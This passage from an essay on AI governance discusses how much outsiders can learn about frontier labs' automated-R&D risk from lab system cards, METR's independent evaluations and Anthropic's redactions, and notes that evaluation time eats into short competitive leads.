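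Labs' own reports are of limited help. Ball quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The companies' warning levels are also hard to compare. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the new models below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of the same month was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

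Independent evaluators can see much more. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An evaluator with that access could run the same tests on every lab's best model and notice a large gap directly.

But the evaluator might not be free to share the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes it knows things its rivals would find useful, as one would expect if every lab has some private advantages. Outsiders can't tell from the published version whether these are small tricks or something larger.

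Evaluation also takes time. An 11-week assessment uses up most of a three-month lead. If research were running ten times faster than today, the lab would make more progress during those 11 weeks than it now makes in two years.
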